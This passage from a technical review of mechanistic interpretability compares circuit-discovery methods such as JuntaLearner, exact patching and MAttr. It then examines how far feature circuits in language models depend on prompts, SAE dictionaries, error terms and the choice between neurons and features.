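Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on attention heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The five tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated sequence of words, and tracking which object is in which box. The table shows averages over all 15 model-task pairs, using the circuit recognition score, which gives small circuits more weight. Kill measures the damage from removing the circuit, and net subtracts the damage to other tasks from kill.

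| Ranking | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, absolute values | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Edge attribution patching, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

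JuntaLearner's default version scores almost the same as exact patching of single heads ranked by signed effect, adding at most 0.01. Keeping the signs improves exact patching by 0.07 to 0.09, so how a method handles negative effects matters far more for these scores than training on sets. FAP ranks by absolute value, so it might lose some performance on the same kind of test.

The tuned version's lead is harder to interpret because the researchers tried 24 to 76 configurations for each combination and picked the best one separately for each score. Exact patching didn't have this advantage.

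JuntaLearner's clearest benefit is speed on large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact patching. Exact patching needs a run for every head, while the compute for a JuntaLearner step doesn't depend on the number of heads.

The evidence for the method's two main ideas is mixed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a statistical model of all their training runs to estimate the effect of each setting. Starting with large sets of heads and shrinking them worked better than using single heads throughout, for all three scores in all three models. They call this the clearest sign that sets matter, but each of the nine estimated gains is smaller than its standard deviation.

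Using all eligible heads as witnesses, held at their clean values, lowered every score in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen, it raised net but lowered kill and faithfulness. None of the three default configurations uses witnesses. Witnesses may have done worse because the sampled sets already expose many of the same interactions, or because the evaluation lets every other head react, so training with witnesses optimises a different quantity from the one the scores measure.

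### Why the two methods disagree

On the 15 combinations, MAttr has higher faithfulness than JuntaLearner's default in eight, while JuntaLearner has higher kill in 12 and higher net in 13. MIB gives a similar split. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared one untuned JuntaLearner run for each of MIB's 12 combinations with the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released, this time including MLP layers in the faithfulness test:

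| Measure on MIB | Better method |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness, by CPR | MAttr |
| Faithfulness, by circuit recognition score | MAttr |
| Faithfulness, by CMD | JuntaLearner |
| Kill and net, by all three summaries | JuntaLearner |

CMD, the average distance from perfect faithfulness, is about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr's score is worse than the 0.68 to 0.75 that Mueller and colleagues reported for random circuits, because its large circuits overshoot the model's logit difference so far that they end up farther from it than circuits that barely work.

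Two differences in training account for most of this pattern. One is that MAttr keeps a set of components and patches everything else, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner patches the set and leaves everything else alone, as a kill test does. When components are redundant, as with OR gates, these goals require different circuits. Arora and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. Training MAttr by patching the top components instead of the rest worsened its scores on CPR and compactness but improved its scores on the versions of those metrics that patch the circuit itself.

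The second difference is that MAttr is rewarded for every increase in the logit difference, even beyond the full model's. This explains its high CPR and poor CMD, but not why it wins on the circuit recognition score, which doesn't reward such overshoot. On MIB, MAttr's faithfulness also rises earlier than JuntaLearner's as circuits grow, which is an advantage for anyone who wants a small circuit that preserves the behaviour.

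Neither comparison is entirely fair. JuntaLearner's developers ran the comparison and introduced kill and net, the scores on which it does best. MAttr's developers designed it around MIB's faithfulness test. On some MIB tasks, the kill and net results are based on as few as 17 prompt pairs.

### From heads to features

JuntaLearner's tests used pools of 144 to 1,024 heads, and on MIB the pools also included MLP layers and the input embedding. An average IOI prompt in Llama-3.2-1B has 4,188 active CLT feature occurrences. A training step wouldn't need more compute with this many candidates, but the runs lasted only 30 to 150 steps, and nobody knows how many steps it would take to separate thousands of features with small effects. If the first sets contained about 14% of the candidates, as they did in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, each would patch about 580 feature occurrences at once.

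To rank CLT features, the method might also need witnesses that are not features. The known backups on IOI are attention heads, which a CLT leaves in place, so they could still compensate if only later features were held at their clean values.

Both methods also learn one ranking for a whole task, while FAP ranks the features of each prompt separately. Training a mask for every prompt would save no computation over exact patching. MAttr used 5,000 steps for SAE features, each with a forward and a backward pass, which is more computation than patching all 4,188 occurrences exactly. If 2,000 prompts shared the same training, it would average only 2.5 steps per prompt.

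A shared ranking works poorly for features that matter on only a few prompts, such as those for particular names. FAP can use one of its 50 places for a "Mary" feature on one prompt and an "Alice" feature on the next, but a task-wide circuit has to include both. The Gemma 9B mask had this problem on IOI. A possible compromise is to learn how features work together across the task, then choose among those active on each prompt. Arora and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, in which a second network predicts the scores for each example.

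## How far the chosen features depend on prompts, dictionaries and units

A task-wide ranking of features works only if the same features matter on most prompts. If they don't, or if another dictionary or kind of unit gives an equally good circuit, a high score doesn't show that the chosen features are the model's mechanism.

### One task, a thousand circuits

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and measures how much these circuits have in common. Each circuit $C_i$ contains the 10% of units with the highest EAP-IG scores on prompt $i$. The shared circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least half of them. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to $S$:

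$$\text{reuse} = \operatorname*{mean}_i \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

The six tasks are IOI, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. The main experiments use heads, MLP layers and MLP neurons in five models. A further experiment uses SAE features in one of them, Gemma-2-2B, and the table shows the results for that model. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own shared circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when each of the other tasks' circuits is removed, as a percentage of its original accuracy.

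| Unit | Reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 91% to 100% on every task | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

The high reuse of heads and MLP layers is partly due to the number of MLP layers in each circuit, since circuits that contain nearly all of them will resemble one another whatever the task. A circuit with 10% of this model's heads and MLP layers has only 24 components, and on every task 20 to 24 of those were among the model's 26 MLP layers.

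Features and neurons show the opposite pattern. Ablating their circuits damages the circuits' own task much more than other tasks, but most of the units change from prompt to prompt. Features are reused more than neurons mainly because of addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Feature reuse on IOI was 22%. Under a stricter rule that counts a feature as shared only if it appears in at least three quarters of the circuits, reuse was at most 8.4% on any task.

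Chen and colleagues' CLT circuits for IOI also vary a lot across prompts. On average, a feature they kept appears on at most 2.5% of the prompts, although some could appear on nearly all.

Features for different names can have the same role, so low reuse across prompts doesn't necessarily mean that the model solves each prompt differently. A removal test on IOI partly supports this explanation. Removing the 256 shared features left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* concludes that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

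The comparison isn't quite fair, because each prompt's own set contains more than 1,000 features, at least four times as many as the shared set. The two results also use different measures, and accuracy can stay at 100% while the correct name becomes much less probable. Still, 256 features that recur across IOI prompts were evidently not necessary for the right answer, at least with the SAE errors left in place, and a researcher who kept only recurring features would have missed the most important ones.

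A larger dictionary could lower reuse by splitting general features into more specific ones, so the researchers tested SAEs four times as wide on addition, IOI and the colour questions. Reuse fell slightly on addition and stayed about the same on the other two tasks.

The choice of attribution method made a bigger difference. For heads and MLP layers, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. For neurons, the two methods' circuits had an overlap of 0.16. In Gemma-2-2B, the two methods' results were much closer on how consistent and specific circuits are than on what the circuits contain, with correlations of 0.92 for reuse and 0.87 for the specificity gap. Conclusions about feature circuits in general may therefore be safer than conclusions about particular features.

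### Different circuits that do the same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. In its main task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should then copy the target. The words come from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions, with fresh words each time, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

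In the largest model, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. So repeating the search with new words changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band. Only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three of its circuits. Yet a circuit tested on the words from another run kept 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy, depending on the model.

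Some edges appeared in only one condition, but they evidently help with words in every frequency band. To test whether such edges were specific to one band, the researchers took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges unique to one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band that the added edges came from and by 73.3 points on the other conditions.

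In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy without the unique edges. This is what we would expect if the models had several interchangeable routes, since a search would need only one of them and small differences between prompts would determine which one it kept.

Redundant features could make equally good circuits for the same task look different. Suppose a task involves ten roles and either of two interchangeable features can fill each role. This gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ circuits of ten features that work equally well. Two of them chosen at random would typically share five of their fifteen distinct features, an overlap of about 0.33, even though every circuit fills the same ten roles.

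But the copying circuits aren't completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer words. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. The asymmetry didn't appear in a second task, subject-verb agreement.

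As a positive control, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt, and confirmed that the models used different components for each rule. The same tests detected this difference, so they can find separate mechanisms when these exist.

The study varies only word frequency and keeps the prompt's structure fixed. Changing the structure may matter more. The study cites work by Franco and colleagues in which the IOI circuits for single prompts fall into families that correspond to sentence templates. The same name mover head can carry different signals in different templates while still copying the name.

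The paper also warns that many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component when testing a circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. Methods with a fixed number of features usually keep all of a feature's outgoing connections too, so two sets of features can have similar faithfulness without acting through the same connections. The experiments didn't include features, so it is still unknown how far feature circuits are interchangeable.

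### What a dictionary fails to separate

A ranking can only choose among the features in the dictionary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared SAE features with features built from labels on the IOI task. They described each prompt by three attributes, namely the indirect object's name, the subject's name and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, such as "the indirect object is Mary", they averaged a head's activation over the prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average $\bar{a}$. Three of these vectors then approximate the activation on any prompt:

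$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{IO} + u_{S} + u_{Pos}$$

To change the indirect object from Mary to Alice, the researchers subtracted the Mary vector and added the Alice vector. They then compared the model's prediction with its prediction after inserting the real activation from a prompt about Alice. The two agreed more than 80% of the time, excluding edits to the subject's name, which often had little effect. A compact description of what these heads represent on IOI therefore exists, but an SAE may not find it.

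Makelov and colleagues trained one group of SAEs on IOI prompts and another on ordinary web text. They let an algorithm choose which features to change on each prompt, so an SAE didn't score lower for dividing the information in an unexpected way.

- With two to six changes, the SAEs trained on IOI could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object.
- The SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more changes for a noticeable effect, and some edits replaced almost the whole reconstruction.
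- SAEs trained on IOI but restricted to random directions did about as well as those trained on web text.

The last result is the most worrying, because researchers normally use general-purpose dictionaries. But it is from 2024 and relied on SAEs that hadn't been tuned thoroughly. Most of the web-text SAEs had only 2 to 12 active features per token and recovered 40% to 90% of the performance lost by replacing the activation with an average. Larger and better-trained dictionaries may do much better.

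Two of the failures they describe would affect any ranking. In one, which they call feature occlusion, an SAE learns features for the stronger of two signals and misses the weaker one. The input that determines where name mover 10.0 attends contains both names, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned many features for indirect objects and few for subjects. When the researchers weakened the indirect object's signal before training, the SAEs learned more subject features.

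The other failure is over-splitting, in which an SAE divides a simple two-way distinction, such as which name comes first, among many features with no clear meaning. One signal could then take up several places in a budget of 50 features, or its features might each score too low to make the cutoff.

### Behaviour that passes through the error term

In GPT-2 small, the damage from removing the error term depends on the layer. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the model's attention layers, replaced each layer's attention output with its reconstruction, which removes the error term, and ran the model on IOI. The logit difference stayed near its usual value for layers 1 to 6, which contain the previous token and induction heads. It fell noticeably for layer 0, which contains most of the duplicate token heads, and for layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads. In the later layers,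 where the name movers are, the logit difference rose, but so did the KL divergence, so the reconstruction was probably distorting the prediction rather than improving it.

As a result, the researchers couldn't trace a complete IOI circuit through these features. They suspect that late layers need a separate feature for each name, and that most names are too rare in the training text for an SAE to learn one.

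Suppose an activation contributes 3 to the logit difference, of which the features carry 1 and the error term carries 2. The same dictionary can then lead to very different conclusions:

| Test | Contribution that remains | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all features, keep the error | 2 of 3 | The features hardly matter |
| Keep all features, remove the error | 1 of 3 | Even a complete feature circuit fails |
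| Keep no features, keep the error | 2 of 3 | An empty circuit is 67% faithful |

The first and third tests are the same experiment, described as testing either what the features contribute or what is left without them. No ranking of the features alone can recover the missing 2, and including the error as a node recovers it only as one large uninterpreted vector.

The IOI result for the 256 shared features is also harder to interpret because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* kept every error term at its clean value, so the error terms could have replaced part of what those features contribute. They couldn't have produced the whole answer on their own, because removing each prompt's own top features severely damaged performance even with the error terms still at their clean values.

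### What a discovery score identifies

Some researchers choose features whose activations rise and fall with a behaviour, without using gradients or patching. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this evidence generally can't determine what changing a feature will do.

Suppose a model has two internal values, $h_1$ and $h_2$, that are equal on every natural prompt. The output $F$ could be either $h_1$ or $h_2$. Both possibilities produce identical data on these prompts, so every correlation, statistical test or trained probe gives the same result for both. But an intervention can raise $h_1$ by 1 and leave $h_2$ alone, which no natural prompt does. This raises the output by 1 if $F = h_1$ and doesn't change it if $F = h_2$.

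Gradients resolve this because they measure how the output responds in directions that the prompts don't explore. For an intervention that changes the activation $H$ by $\Delta(H)$, the average first-order effect is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\right]$$

Attribution patching calculates this quantity when $\Delta$ is the change to the corrupted value. Guo and colleagues compare it with predictions from linear probes, which fit the output to a feature's activation over many prompts. They divide the gap between the two into three parts. The model's response may be curved, so a slope fitted over many prompts differs from the local slope. The probe may reflect other variables that change with the feature but that the intervention does not change. The size of the change may also vary with the model's sensitivity to it.

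The tests covered four combinations of model and SAE, drawn from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, on eleven tasks. Among features whose removal had any effect, gradients predicted the direction of the effect 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for probes. The probes did worse than chance probably because they read only the last token, and so predict no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt.

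In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first by an activation-based score barely changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activation only a quarter as much. The researchers picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how often a feature's rank and its effect differ like this.

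This is a good argument for ranking features by gradients, but it doesn't make the ranking unique. The effect $\alpha(\Delta)$ depends on the intervention. A feature that is equally active on the clean and corrupted prompts scores zero under patching, but setting its activation to zero could have a large effect. The score also estimates the effect of changing one feature, so it can't show whether a different set of features would work as well.

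### Neurons in place of features

Features themselves may be unnecessary for finding small circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that earlier comparisons favoured SAEs because they used the wrong neurons. An MLP layer first computes a bank of neuron activations $h$ and then mixes them to produce its output:

$$m = W_{down}\,h$$

Marks and colleagues' baseline used single entries of outputs such as $m$, and each entry combines many neurons. The entries of $h$ are more natural units because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to them one by one, which favors storing information in single neurons.

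The researchers repeated the subject-verb agreement experiments in Llama-3.1 8B. They used 300 prompt pairs for each of the four sentence structures to find circuits and 40 others to test them, and they used averages as replacement values. SAE circuits could include error terms if these scored highly enough. With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from entries of the MLP output, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

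The remaining gap closed after switching to a version of RelP that also holds the attention weights fixed. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped the SAEs for MLP outputs only slightly and didn't help those for the residual stream. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in experiments with integrated gradients in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

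Neurons need no extra training, and they leave no error term because they are part of the original model. They can also support a recognisable explanation. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

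The case for using features instead of neurons rests partly on their giving smaller circuits. In Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that shared circuits averaged 226 features or 2,242 neurons and were about equally necessary for the tasks. But each prompt's circuit keeps the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons, and the top 10% of only those features with a nonzero score. That leaves about 24,000 neurons but only 1,100 to 3,100 features per prompt, so much of the tenfold difference comes from how the cutoff is applied. The result shows that a small set of features can be about as necessary as a large set of neurons, but it doesn't show that a smaller set of neurons would have been less necessary.

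Features may also be easier to understand than neurons, which matters more when a person has to read the circuit. In Marks and colleagues' study, human raters found high-scoring features much more interpretable than high-scoring neurons, although many of those neurons were the mixed kind. Some MLP neurons in the agreement circuits are also hard to describe. One activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

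The agreement tasks also favour small circuits, because the model only has to distinguish singular from plural. IOI requires it to keep track of names, which it does mostly with attention heads. An SAE trained on attention outputs can divide a head's output into parts, which MLP neurons can't do. Kissane and colleagues used such features to work out what the position signal in the IOI circuit represents. Three features in layer 5 suggested that the model tracks whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and".

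They tested this idea without the SAE, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with those from other prompts. When the other prompts had different names and extra text but kept the name on the same side of "and", about 93% of the logit difference remained, measured against setting the outputs to zero. When the other prompts differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", about 43% remained. CLT features couldn't have split these attention outputs either.
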